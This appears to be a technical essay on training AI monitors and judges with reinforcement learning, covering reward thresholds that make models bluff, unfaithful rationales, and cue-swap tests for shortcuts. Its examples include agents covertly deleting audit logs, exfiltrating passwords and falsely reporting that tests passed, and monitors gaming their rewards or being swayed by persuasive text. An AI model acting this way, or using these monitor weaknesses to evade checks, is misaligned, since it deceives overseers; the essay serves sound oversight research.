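Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when a reward of this kind makes a model stop looking for evidence. They used GRPO to train small language models to check Python functions. The model can answer "buggy" and give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails. A program tests the input, and the model receives a reward of *r* if the function fails. The model can also answer "correct" and receive a reward of *b* without any check.

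The researchers always rewarded the answer "correct" on buggy functions, even though they knew which functions were buggy, to imitate bugs that a developer's tests would miss.

Let *p* be the chance that the model's counterexample works. On a buggy function, answering "buggy" earns *pr* on average and "correct" earns *b*. Bottman and Oblomkov computed advantages by subtracting the group's mean reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. If *k* of *n* rollouts answer "correct", the expected advantages are:

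- for "correct", ((*n* − *k*)/*n*) × (*b* − *pr*);
- for "buggy", (*k*/*n*) × (*pr* − *b*).

Training on buggy functions therefore favours the honest answer when *pr*/*b* > 1. One model in the study had *p* = 0.735, and *b* was 0.3, so *r* had to exceed 0.41.

This leaves out the functions that are correct. For those functions, the unchecked verdict is right, and each update towards "correct" also makes the model somewhat more likely to call buggy functions correct.

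To include this effect, let *h* be the chance that the model answers "buggy" on a given function. The push from that function's group is proportional to *h*(1 − *h*) times the difference in average reward between the two answers. The difference is *pr* − *b* on a buggy function and −*b* on a correct one. Let *W*(buggy) and *W*(correct) be the sums of *h*(1 − *h*) over each class, and let *s* measure how strongly an update on a correct function moves the verdict on a buggy one, compared with an update on another buggy function. The model becomes more honest when

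*W*(buggy) × (*pr* − *b*) − *s* × *W*(correct) × *b* > 0

which is the same as

*pr*/*b* > 1 + *s* × *W*(correct)/*W*(buggy)

Strictly, *p* is now an average that gives more weight to functions on which the model is undecided. If the two sums are equal and *s* is 1, the threshold is 2. The researchers estimated it at about 2.1 for both their code models at the start of training. The threshold falls during training because *h*(1 − *h*) approaches zero once the model reliably calls correct functions correct.

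The formula predicts that a run with a ratio between 1 and about 2.1 will first drift towards bluffing and then recover, and the code runs fit this:

| *pr*/*b* | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B: buggy functions caught / correct ones passed | Phi-3.5-mini: buggy functions caught / correct ones passed |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 66% / 80% | 65% / 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% / 100% | 3% / 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% / 97% | 49% / 94% |
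| 2 | 74% / 79% | 66% / 78% |
| 3 | 93% / 45% | 87% / 52% |

At 1.25, the share of buggy functions caught fell to 0% for the first model and 7% for the second, then rose. It was still rising when the runs ended, after 100 and 200 steps respectively.

At a ratio of 3, both models called about half of the correct functions buggy. The same mechanism explains this, but here the buggy functions influence how the models judge correct ones. The researchers had predicted such a ceiling at a ratio of about 2.2. In an extreme case, they trained the first model on buggy functions alone at a ratio of 1.25. It caught 92% of them after 10 steps, but after 30 steps it called every correct function buggy.

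Bottman and Oblomkov also ran the experiment on logic puzzles and on school maths problems, where "I don't know" was the unchecked answer. Across all seven combinations of model and task, no run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as giving the honest verdict at most 20% of the time. Some runs with a ratio slightly below 1 also avoided collapse. On the maths problems, a model with a ratio of 0.94 still answered 94% of the questions, because training had made its answers more accurate.

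### Why the check has to be real

Bottman and Oblomkov added a control with random rewards to test whether the improvement in evidence kept these runs from failing. They used the logic puzzles, in which the model decides whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. The verdict "does not follow" normally requires a complete list of what does follow as evidence, while "follows" receives *b* even without a valid proof. In the control, "does not follow" received *r* at random, whatever the list contained, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. The random reward therefore had the same average as the evidence-based reward at the start.

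The researchers compared nine pairs of runs with ratios below 1. All nine runs with random rewards collapsed. Of the nine runs with the real check, five ended at least 60% honest, two collapsed and two finished in between.

The four pairs at a ratio of 0.95 show why. With the real check, honesty first fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85% as the share of valid lists rose from 77% to about 87%, which raised the current ratio above 1. The title refers to this race between improving evidence and spreading bluffs. With random rewards, bad lists were rewarded as much as good ones, so the lists didn't improve.

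Since *p* rises during training, a developer can reward evidence heavily at first and less later. The developer cuts the reward once *pr*/*b* > 1 at the lower reward, given the model's current success rate. On the easier puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3 and then cut the ratio to 0.95, calculated with the original success rate. The model stayed at least 89% honest.

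On harder puzzles, training first rewarded only valid evidence, which raised *p* from 0.66 to 0.77. At a reward level where the original model's ratio was 0.92, the ratio for the model prepared this way was 1.07. Three runs starting from the prepared model ended 78–82% honest, compared with 20–47% for three runs starting from the original.

The models that collapsed on the easier puzzles no longer distinguished true from false cases in their outputs, but their activations still contained the distinction. A probe trained before reinforcement learning separated the two with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99 in the collapsed models.

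The evidence is strongest for the threshold at 1. The ceiling appeared only in the code experiments, which had one run per model at each ratio. The researchers tested random rewards and the schedule only on logic puzzles. All the models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters.

### From counterexamples to quotes

Bottman and Oblomkov trained no agent monitors, so applying their work to monitors is an inference. A "misbehaviour" verdict with a quote corresponds to a "buggy" verdict with a counterexample, and "benign" corresponds to "correct".

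One difference that helps the developer is that, if the labels are right, a monitor gets no reward for calling a misbehaving transcript "benign". It does get rewarded when the labels miss the misbehaviour, as some did in Jiang and colleagues' first set.

Even with perfect labels, the benign transcripts still push the monitor towards "benign". Setting the payment for the bluff to zero in the formula gives the condition for flagging more of the misbehaviour:

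*W*(misbehaving) × *pr* > *s* × *W*(benign) × *b*

If the two sums are equal and *s* is 1, the condition is again *pr*/*b* > 1. Suppose 40% of the monitor's flags on misbehaving transcripts come with an acceptable quote. With *r* = *b* = 1, training would at first make the monitor flag less. Raising the reward for a supported flag to 2.5 would balance the pushes toward and away from flagging, and a higher reward would start to produce false alarms on benign transcripts.

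*AgentWatcher*'s overlap reward is exactly 1 for a correct "No" and at most 1 for a supported "Yes", so it favours "No" unless the monitor copies every instruction perfectly. That could explain why the version trained with it let slightly more attacks through and disrupted fewer clean tasks, if those differences are real.

A larger *r*, like a larger penalty for misses, may have little effect under standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation. A developer who wants to use a larger *r* should leave out that division, as Bottman and Oblomkov did.

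The random-reward control is also relevant to the choice of check. A text search accepts an irrelevant sentence as readily as the deletion command, so a reward based on it wouldn't favour better passages. A reward based on an overlap check or a competent judge would, and *p* could then rise during training. The developer could start with a high *r* and lower it as more quotes pass, while tracking the false-positive rate on benign transcripts. Separate tests are needed to show whether the rest of the monitor's rationale is faithful.

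### Misbehaviour spread over many steps

Some misbehaviour can't be shown by quoting a single passage. An agent might read a password at step 12, write it to a file at step 30 and upload the file at step 71. Each step could be part of an ordinary task. Even the covert deletion in the running example requires two passages: the command and the user's request, which didn't ask for the deletion. A reward function that accepts only one span would either give no credit in such cases or train the monitor to quote the upload and leave out the passages that show why it was wrong.

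The developer can let the monitor cite a list of passages and have annotators mark every step that the charge depends on. If the charge depends on three steps, a list that includes two of them might earn two-thirds of the reward. The judge in the third check should read the request and the whole list together, because no single passage would be enough to support the charge.

The removal test also changes. Removing any one of the three steps should weaken the verdict if all three are necessary. But if the agent uploaded the file twice, removing one upload should not weaken it, because the other upload is still in the transcript.

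Omissions are harder to support with quotes. When an agent reports that all tests passed but never ran them, the monitor can quote the report but not the missing test run. A program can search the list of commands for a test run, and the developer can accept the search result as the second piece of evidence.

*SeekJudge* (2026) describes a judge that collects evidence from several steps to assess agents that operate a computer through its screen. The judge consists of four agents that share one underlying model. Two of them summarise each step in a timeline. A third reads the timeline and decides whether it contains enough evidence to judge. If not, the third agent picks one screenshot, sends the fourth a specific question about it, and adds the answer to its notes. It repeats this until it can judge.

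A monitor could work through a long transcript in the same way and attach an exact quote to each answer. The summaries would be the weak point. If the entry for step 71 says only that the agent uploaded a file, the monitor may never check what was in it. The first model in extract-and-evaluate monitoring made a similar omission on SHADE-Arena, where it left out suspicious passages. Listing file names, recipients and commands word for word in the timeline would reduce that risk, but would give the monitor more text to read.

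## Checking whether the written reasons produced the verdict

A monitor can quote the right command even when it based its verdict on the phrase "clean up". Checks on quoted passages catch some of these cases, but most of a rationale is argument, which these checks don't cover. A person who reviews flagged transcripts may rely on that argument to decide what to do.

Rewarding only the verdict doesn't train the monitor to write accurate reasons, because a correct guess reinforces whatever text came with it. Sun, Bai and colleagues point out in *Judging the Justification* (2026) that two judges that are right equally often earn the same reward, however different their rationales are. Suppose an agent deletes the audit logs without being asked, and the monitor flags it for emailing the logs to an outsider, which never happened. The verdict is still correct, so training makes the monitor more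 likely to repeat the false claim about the email.

### False, idle and incomplete rationales

Suppose the same agent had written "I'll clean up the workspace first", and the monitor flags the transcript because of that phrase. Its rationale can go wrong in several ways:

- A false rationale describes something that didn't happen, such as the email.
- An idle rationale is true but played no part. It describes the deletion accurately, but the monitor would have flagged the transcript without the deletion.
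- An incomplete rationale omits the cue that decided the case. Say the deletion alone brought the monitor to a 40% probability of misbehaviour and the phrase raised it to 70%, but the rationale mentions only the deletion.

A false rationale can still be faithful. If the monitor misread a log line as evidence of an email and flagged the transcript for that reason, its rationale accurately describes what produced the verdict. A reviewer can catch that mistake by checking the transcript. Idle and incomplete rationales are harder to catch because everything in them may be true, so the developer has to experiment on the monitor to detect them.

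### Four tests

The easiest test is to ask for the verdict before the rationale, or without one, and compare it with the verdict the monitor gives after writing its reasons. If the two agree on 95% of transcripts, writing the reasons rarely changes the verdict. The reasons may still be accurate, because the monitor may have detected the deletion while reading and described it correctly afterwards. If the verdicts often differ, writing the reasons has some effect, but the test doesn't show which part of the text was responsible.

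The developer can also take the monitor's full rationale, keep only the first quarter, half or three quarters, and have the monitor give its verdict immediately. If most verdicts already match those reached with the full rationale before the text mentions the deletion, the sentences about the deletion came too late to produce them. Again, the deletion itself may still have influenced the verdict from the start. A rationale cut off mid-argument is also an unusual input, which can change the verdict.

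A stronger intervention is to replace the rationale with one for the opposite verdict. The developer takes a transcript that the monitor flagged, inserts a rationale for why the agent did nothing wrong, and lets the monitor add the verdict. If the verdict changes to "benign", the rationale can change the monitor's output. If it stays "misbehaviour", the monitor may not have used the rationale, or may have compared it with the transcript and correctly rejected it. Frequent switching can also be a weakness, because a monitor whose correct verdicts change after any persuasive paragraph is easy to fool.

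These three tests check whether the rationale influenced the verdict. Researchers can also insert a cue and count how often the rationale mentions it. This checks whether the rationale describes what influenced the verdict, which is closer to what a reviewer needs to know.

### A cue test with invented counts

A developer takes 400 benign transcripts and runs the monitor on three versions of each: the original, one in which the agent says "clean up", and one with a neutral phrase of the same length. The neutral phrase is a control, because any edit can change some verdicts.

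| | Original | Neutral phrase | "Clean up" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts flagged | 20 | 28 | 120 |
| Changed from "benign" to "misbehaviour" | – | 12 | 104 |
| Changed from "misbehaviour" to "benign" | – | 4 | 4 |

The developer then reads the rationales for the 104 new flags and finds 13 that give "clean up" as a reason. About 12 of the 104 changes would probably have happened with any inserted phrase, so "clean up" itself caused about 92. Even if all 13 mentions are among those 92, the other 79 rationales (86%) omit the phrase that decided the verdict.

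The count should cover only the changed verdicts. The phrase made no difference on most of the other 296 transcripts, so their rationales omit nothing by not mentioning it. The developer should also ignore rationales that mention the phrase only in passing.

The test can expose an incomplete rationale only for cues the developer thought to insert. A rationale that gives the inserted phrase as its reason is faithful, but the verdict still rests on a shortcut.

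### Judges that don't mention the cue

Several experiments have applied this test to language models prompted to compare two texts and explain their choice. These models were not monitors trained by reinforcement learning. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached invented labels to the answers, such as a date of 2025 or 1950. Judges preferred the answer with the newer date. On the dataset LitBench, swapping the dates shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% and Gemini's by 4%. The judges never mentioned the labels in their justifications and instead praised qualities such as clarity, fluency or completeness. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) likewise found that judges rarely acknowledged an inserted cue, even when it changed their verdicts sharply.

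A label can also change a judge's reasons without changing its verdict, and counting changed verdicts would miss this. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) therefore also compare the explanations in *Faithful or Fabricated?*. Their judges choose between two summaries that carry no labels, correct labels saying what kind of system wrote each one, swapped labels, or an impressive but meaningless badge. They found that the labels and badges substantially affected both the rankings and the explanations.

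Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, also leave out cues that affect their answers to ordinary questions. In earlier work that Tapwal and colleagues summarise, these models seldom mentioned the hints they had received, even when the hints clearly influenced their answers. Writing more before the verdict doesn't by itself ensure that the written reasons include the cue.

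### AdaGuard's comparison with and without reasoning

Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) built the first test into the training of AdaGuard, a content guardrail that checks a user's message against a list of written policies and gives a verdict on each. This AdaGuard is a different system from the agent guard of the same name by Feng and colleagues. It can reason about every policy, about none, or only about those it labels hard.

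When the model chooses to reason about a policy in this last, adaptive mode, the researchers also sample a verdict without reasoning. The reward for correctness depends on both:

| Verdict with reasoning | Verdict without reasoning | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | +1.5 |
| wrong | right | −1.25 |
| wrong | wrong | −0.75 |
| right | right | +1.0, or +0.8 if the training data label the policy easy |

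When the model labels a policy easy and gives a correct verdict without reasoning, the reward is 1.0. A second language model, GPT-OSS-120B, rates the written reasoning, and its rating raises or lowers the rewards in the table.

The researchers used supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. These results are for their version of Gemma4-E4B, an open model they describe as having 4 billion parameters.

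| Mode | F1, average over all benchmarks | F1 on policies kept out of training | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 89.3 | 86.6 | 2.6 s |
| Reasoning on every policy | 89.7 | 88.2 | 11.6 s |
| Adaptive | 90.3 | 88.2 | 7.5 s |

Reasoning added at most 1.6 points in this table. It helped more on hard policies, where it raised the F1 of a second model, Nemotron-Nano-4B, from 21.8 to 44.9.

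Comparing individual verdicts reveals more about the text's influence. Near the end of training, on the policies the Gemma model chose to reason about, reasoning changed about 23% of verdicts from wrong to right and about 17% from right to wrong. It did not affect whether the remaining 60% or so were correct. For Nemotron, reasoning changed 20% from wrong to right and 18% from right to wrong.

Some of these changes may be due to chance. Two verdicts without reasoning could also disagree on a difficult policy, and if they were equally accurate, corrections and errors would be equally common. Sampling a second verdict without reasoning would show how much of the 40% comes from the written reasoning.

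The ablations, in which the researchers removed parts of the reward, mainly show what controls the amount of reasoning. Without the comparison reward, the adaptive model gave reasoning for nearly every policy after about 60 training steps. With that reward but no quality rating, it gave reasoning for 25% of policies and reached an F1 of 78.1. Adding the rating raised these figures to 37% and 80.0, about the same F1 as the versions that nearly always reasoned. None of the ablations tested whether the stated reasons produced the verdict. The comparison reward favours text that turns a wrong verdict into a right one, whether or not the text names the evidence that changed the verdict.

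### Verdict first or reasons first

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *YuFeng-XGuard*, compared the two orders before and after GRPO. YuFeng-XGuard is also a content guardrail, and its reward does not include a score for the explanation. The right safe-or-unsafe verdict adds 0.5, the right risk category adds another 0.5, and a wrong format subtracts 0.2. The researchers trained on 2 million examples and tested on eight groups of benchmarks. The table gives F1 for some groups and a simple average over all eight.

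| Benchmarks | Fine-tuned: verdict first | Fine-tuned: reasons first | After GRPO: verdict first | After GRPO: reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 78.5 | 78.4 | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| Responses | 80.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 | 80.9 |
| Multilingual prompts | 76.3 | 74.2 | 76.5 | 79.3 |
| Responses to attacks | 83.8 | 82.1 | 83.9 | 83.6 |
| Average of all eight groups | 79.3 | 78.0 | 79.7 | 80.2 |

Writing the reasons first lowered F1 in all eight groups before GRPO and raised it in six afterwards. Lin and colleagues conclude that GRPO aligned the model's reasoning with correct outcomes. Their released model nevertheless uses only supervised fine-tuning and gives its verdict first, because that is faster. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that follows the verdict cannot have produced it and can at best accurately describe what the model had already worked out.

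Higher accuracy when the monitor writes its reasons first doesn't prove that those reasons are faithful either. The GRPO rollouts contained an explanation as well as a label, so the model may have got better at answering because it had practised that format. Writing can also improve the verdict in ways that the stated reasons don't mention. For example, a monitor that summarises forty steps of a transcript may notice the deletion again and flag the agent because of it, but cite the agent's tone in its conclusion.

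Reasoning can raise accuracy by making a shortcut easier to use. Suppose a monitor that answers immediately is right on 80% of the "clean up" training transcripts. When it writes its reasoning first, it detects the phrase more reliably, bases its verdict on it, and is right on 90%. If its rationales mention the deletion whenever there is one, they will look excellent on the transcripts that contain misbehavior. The gain would disappear on transcripts where the phrase is uninformative, but it would still show up in ordinary validation accuracy.

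### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

The best evidence that reinforcement learning makes written reasons worse comes from generative reward models. These models compare two responses to a request, write reasons and choose the better response. Developers then use the choices to train other models.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, broke people's explanations of such choices into lists of separate points. Another language model then counted how many of these points a judge had found. Each point in the judge's list could match only one human point, so one vague remark could not earn credit more than once.

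In one example, a user asked for advertisements of no more than 100 characters. OpenAI's models o3-mini and o3 both chose the response that people preferred. o3-mini's written reasons included the response's emojis and its claim that its advertisements were under 100 characters, but none of the four reasons people gave. o3 checked the lengths, and its written reasons included three of the four.

The researchers then trained judges with GRPO, using two different rewards. One depended only on the verdict. The other multiplied the verdict reward by a score for matching the human reasons, so a wrong verdict still earned nothing. That score gave more credit for putting the important reasons first. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, made a similar comparison with PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm. Their stricter reward was 1 only if the verdict was right and a second model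 found that the rationale contained the decisive points of a reference explanation. They measured spurious correctness, the share of right verdicts whose rationales fail that check.

| Judge and measure | Before reinforcement learning | Verdict reward | Verdict and reasons reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO judge: human reasons found, general requests | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| GRPO judge: human reasons found, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
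| GRPO judge: reasons that praise one response without comparing | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |
| PPO judge, 14B: spurious correctness | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| PPO judge, 8B: spurious correctness | 45.8% | 44.6% | 34.6% |

The 14B judge's accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.5% under the verdict reward, so a developer who logged only accuracy would have seen an improvement. Wang and colleagues argue that the reasons got worse because checking evidence is laborious and hardly changes the reward, so training moves the judge towards easier cues and vaguer statements. The 8B judge's spurious correctness fell slightly, which is a reason for caution, but it rose by 1.3 and 2.2 points on two other benchmarks.

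Wang and colleagues call right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but their results can be explained without an intention to deceive. Their measures also check whether a judge's reasons match the reference reasons, not whether those reasons produced the verdict. A judge could find a valid reason that the reference omits, or give the expected reasons after reaching its verdict on other grounds.

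The shift towards unsupported statements is the most relevant finding for a misbehaviour monitor. A monitor could write "the agent behaved suspiciously" to justify any flag, much as a judge could write "this response is more detailed" to justify any preference. It is unknown whether monitors degrade as much, because these judges had to choose between two responses and could praise one of them, which a monitor reading a single transcript can't do.

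### Rewarding good reasons

Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict also improved the verdicts. On JudgeBench, a difficult test for AI judges, Wang and colleagues' 14B model scored 70.0% when only its verdicts were rewarded and 79.1% when its reasons were rewarded too. Their 30B model rose from 75.7% to 82.0%. The reward still has to include the verdict, because when they rewarded the reasons alone, the model gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

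Part of the benefit may come from groups in which every verdict is right. With a verdict-only reward, GRPO gives every rollout in such a group an advantage of zero, so the group provides no training signal. Suppose four rollouts correctly flag a transcript and their rationales score 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Once these scores count toward the reward, the advantages are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. In the "clean up" data, this would push a monitor that relies on the phrase to look for the deletion even on transcripts where the phrase already points to the right verdict.

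Sun and colleagues use such cases without reinforcement learning or reference explanations. Their method, DeCert, scores a rationale on whether its claims are sound, whether it covers the important issues, and whether those claims support the verdict. It combines the three scores using a geometric mean, so one poor score lowers the result more than it would in an ordinary average. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, for example, have a geometric mean of 0.43 and an ordinary average of 0.63. The researchers then train the judge to prefer the better of two sampled judgments, including pairs in which both verdicts are right. Adding those pairs raised the share of comparisons that a judge got right in both response orders from 46.7% to 52.9% on one benchmark and from 39.1% to 42.6% on another.

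Another test of DeCert measured whether the rationales follow the evidence. It involved editing one response so that an important issue changed, then checking whether the assessment of that issue in the rationale changed too. For a Llama model, DeCert raised the share of rationales with a changed assessment from 64.5% to 88.9% and reduced the share that repeated an outdated claim from 34.0% to 11.1%.

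A developer could test a monitor the same way by changing the deletion command into one that only lists files. If the rationale still mentions a deletion, it isn't following the transcript. Even if the rationale changes, the verdict may still depend on the phrase. Sun and colleagues say their tests don't establish that the rationales reflect how the model decides.

### When the judge of rationales prefers good style

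Rewarding a monitor for the quality of its rationales requires a judge, and the judge may also rely on shortcuts. Tapwal and colleagues found that wordiness and a confident tone could sway judges even when they compared identical summaries. A monitor trained against such a judge could learn to write longer, more confident rationales without getting any better at reading the transcript.

Kazemi Rad and colleagues acknowledge that AdaGuard's quality judge has stylistic biases, and they limit how much good writing can raise the reward. The judge's rating can multiply a reward by anything from 0.5 to 1.5, but good prose can't reduce the penalty for a wrong verdict or make unnecessary reasoning score higher than correctly skipping it. Style can still matter when reasoning corrects an error, because the reward for that correction ranges from 0.75 with the worst rating to 2.25 with the best.

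The R-Align benchmark may have a related problem. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference explanations, graded other models' rationales against them, and was also one of the models tested. Its spurious correctness was the lowest at 5.6%, and the next best model scored 11.7%. Gemini may give the best reasons, but it may also favour explanations that resemble its own. Lai and colleagues checked its grading against human annotators, which makes gross errors less likely but doesn't rule out such a preference.

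Checking a rationale against a fixed list of points leaves less room for style to affect the score than giving it a general rating does. When Wang and colleagues replaced the model that did the matching with a stronger one, the scores hardly changed. But people have to write the lists. This may be less work for monitors, because a developer who stages an attack already knows which points a good rationale should contain, for example that the agent deleted the audit logs, that the user hadn't asked for it, and that the agent concealed it.

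Another option is to make the verdict depend on the written evidence. In Tapwal and colleagues' method, Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first writes notes with quotations, then scores the summaries using only those notes, and finally ranks them. This made the judge's rankings and explanations markedly less sensitive to labels. A separate model that saw only the notes, much as in extract-and-evaluate monitoring, would have to base its verdict on them. The developer would still have to insert "clean up" and compare both the notes and the verdicts.

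## Swapping cues during training and repairing a monitor that follows them

A developer can insert "clean up" and count the changed verdicts on any saved version of a monitor. By repeating this test during training, the developer can see when a shortcut appears and go back to an earlier version.

### Testing saved versions

Before training starts, the developer sets aside, say, 200 benign and 200 misbehaving transcripts that never enter the training data. Then:

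1. For each suspected cue, copy every transcript and change only that cue.
2. Run the model on the originals and the copies before reinforcement learning begins.
3. Run each saved version on the same files, for example after every 100 updates.
4. For each cue, compare how often the model flags the originals and the copies, separately for benign and misbehaving transcripts.

The edit depends on the cue:

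- **Keywords:** insert the phrase into benign transcripts and remove it from misbehaving ones.
- **Padding:** add harmless steps, such as directory listings. *BabelJudge* is one reason to include this edit: *BabelJudge* (2026) lists a preference for longer transcripts, even when the extra steps add nothing, among the biases of judges that compare agents' work.
- **Reformatting:** change headings, code blocks, field names or empty fields.
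- **Attack templates:** reword the role-play around a harmful request and keep the request.

A monitor that calls everything benign passes all of these tests, because no edit changes its verdict. The developer therefore also needs pairs in which the evidence changes and the cue stays the same. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) built such pairs from a simulated customer-support agent by inserting one fault into a correct run and replaying the edited tool calls, so that every result still came from the environment. A prompted judge with 8 billion parameters caught 99% of the faults but also flagged all 100 clean runs, so it could not tell faulty runs from clean ones. A judge with 14 billion parameters caught 86% of the faults and flagged no clean runs.

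*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested judges that check responses against a rubric, using 493 pairs in which one response was written to satisfy the rubric and the other to violate it. The verdict changed as it should in only 37.7% of pairs and did not change at all in 39.6%.

The prompt, sampling settings and software have to stay the same when saved versions of the monitor are compared. Mohammadi gave one judge only the user's request and the agent's reply, and it flagged between 34% and 76% of four types of fault that it could not see. With the same prompt on a newer version of the software that runs the model, it flagged 20% to 26%. A change of that size between two saved versions of the monitor could easily be mistaken for an effect of training.

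### "Clean up" in 200 benign pairs

Suppose a saved version flags 8 of the 200 benign transcripts without the phrase and 52 with it, a rise of 44/200, or 22 percentage points. The uncertainty depends on how many individual verdicts changed in each direction. Assume these counts:

| | Flagged with phrase | Not flagged with phrase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged without phrase | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Not flagged without phrase | 47 | 145 | 192 |
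| Total | 52 | 148 | 200 |

Only the 47 and the 3, the discordant pairs, carry information about the phrase. With *b* = 47, *c* = 3 and *n* = 200, the rise is (*b* − *c*)/*n* and its standard error is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n* = √(50 − 9.68)/200 ≈ 0.032

The 95% confidence interval is 22 ± 1.96 × 3.2 points, or about 16 to 28. The assumed counts have little effect on its width. Even if all 8 original flags had disappeared and 52 new ones had appeared, the interval would be 15 to 29. Sample size matters more, because with 100 pairs, the number of comparisons *The Judge Who Never Admits* used per dataset and cue, the interval would extend about 9 points either side.

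Some of the rise may predate training. Suppose that before reinforcement learning the model flagged 10 of the same 200 transcripts without the phrase and 18 with it, a rise of 4 points. Training then accounts for 18 of the 22 points. The two rises are not quite independent, since both models were tested on the same transcripts. A better way to get an interval for the 18 points is therefore to resample the transcripts many times, keeping all four verdicts on each one together, and use the spread of the results. If the rises were independent, and adding the phrase before training had created 11 flags and removed 3, the interval would be about 11 to 25 points.

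A third copy with a neutral phrase of the same length is still useful as a control. If the monitor reports probabilities, the developer should compare those too. A rise from 0.1 to 0.4 doesn't change the verdict if the threshold is 0.5, but it is an early sign of the shortcut.

Testing 10 cues on 20 saved versions gives 200 intervals, and about 10 of them would exclude zero by chance even if no cue had any effect. A single such interval is therefore weak evidence, but an effect that grows over several versions and appears again on fresh transcripts is much stronger.

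### When the edit changes the meaning

An edit to the phrase "clean up" should touch only a remark by the agent that neither grants permission nor discloses the act, because elsewhere the phrase can be evidence. If it occurs in the user's request, removing it also removes the permission to delete files, and the correct verdict may change from "benign" to "misbehaviour". If the agent announces "I'll clean up the old logs" before deleting them, the deletion is arguably no longer covert. Padding and reformatting also need care, since an added command needs a realistic result, and in some languages a change of indentation changes what a program does.

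*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the checks for small text classifiers. GPT-4o makes a minimal edit that removes the suspected cue, a program confirms that the cue is gone, and a different model, Qwen3-32B, judges whether the meaning is preserved. If not, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. *UNMASK* then measures how much the classifier's probability changes between the original and edited text. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, BERT depended on 9 of 10 candidate cues and RoBERTa on 6, although both had trained on the same data.

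Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, used a strong model to discard edits that reversed which of two responses was better. They also counted only judgments that were correct before the edit, which separates bias from inability. In the worked example, 47 of the 192 initially correct verdicts became wrong, or 24.5%. This measure ignores the 3 verdicts that went from wrong to correct, so the neutral phrase is even more important as a control here than for the 22-point rise.

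The model that checks the edits may also treat "clean up" as suspicious, so a person should read a random sample of pairs without knowing which copy is the original. If none of 50 sampled pairs shows a change of meaning, the true share that do is probably below 6%, or about 12 of the 200. Even if all 12 were among the new flags, the flag rate would still rise by 17 points in the other 188.

### A monitor that copied the other model's stopping point

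The closest published case of a shortcut in a monitor trained by reinforcement learning is in *Behavior Cue Reasoning* (Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu, 2026). The monitor checks another model's reasoning for wasted effort, not misbehaviour, and decides when to stop it. The "behavior cues" of the title are markers that the reasoning model learns to write whenever its working answer changes, not cues in the sense used here.

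The monitor was Qwen3-8B with its own reasoning switched off, and it could answer only "continue" or "stop". The researchers trained it with PPO on reasoning they had generated in advance from AIME maths contest problems and a text-based cooking game. When the reasoning would end in a correct answer, stopping at that same answer earned a reward of 1, plus up to 0.2 for stopping early. When the reasoning would never reach a correct answer, stopping anywhere earned 1 plus the same bonus. Continuing past the natural end brought a penalty of 1.

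In every setting, the untrained model tended to collapse quickly into always answering "continue" or always answering "stop", so the researchers added a small reward for "continue" to prevent constant "stop" answers. When the monitor had to decide after every step of plain reasoning, training still diverged, and in the cooking game the monitor earned no reward and settled into a constant answer. The task became learnable when the researchers asked for a decision only after the working answer changed, which cut out the long stretches where it stayed the same.

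On the maths problems, however, the monitor then learned to predict where the reasoning would end on its own and to stop it just before that point. This saved some effort on correct solutions but little on hopeless ones. The reward helps explain this behaviour, because stopping just before the end earns about 1 out of a possible 1.2.

Cui and colleagues removed the shortcut by hiding the reasoning from the monitor. It saw only the sequence of working answers and the number of lines between them, and learned to cut up to 50% of the wasted tokens.

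The researchers did only one training run per setting, and they inferred the shortcut from the monitor's behaviour without a paired test. The compressed view also depends on a reasoning model trained to write the markers. The markers did not solve safety monitoring either. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the same kind of monitor on labelled examples to recognise unsafe moves in a grid game, and its F1 rose only from 58% to 60%.

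### Choosing a repair

Where the cue effect appeared during training is the cheapest guide to a repair. Here is an invented record for the "clean up" monitor:

| Updates | Rise in flags when the phrase is added | Misbehaviour caught with the phrase removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 points | 55% |
| 100 | 6 points | 68% |
| 200 | 13 points | 70% |
| 300 | 22 points | 69% |

After update 100, the monitor learned to rely on the phrase and hardly anything else. Returning to the update-100 version lowers detection by one point and removes most of the shortcut. If the two columns had risen together, going back would have lost real skill. Either way, the data or the reward has to change before further training, or the monitor will learn the phrase again.

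**New counterexamples** are the best default when the developer can produce transcripts that break the correlation, and they are the best-tested option on a language-model judge. Zhao and colleagues wanted a judge that rejects answers with no content. They took 20,000 examples from a training set of 160,000, had GPT-4o-mini write new solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it wrong. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter judge on all 180,000 examples. On a set of general reasoning questions, the new judge accepted one empty opening phrase 2.0% of the time, compared with 10.9% for an earlier judge with the same base model but without the additions. The new judge also accepted bare punctuation less often, though the additions were all sentences. Its agreement with GPT-4o's verdicts stayed the same.

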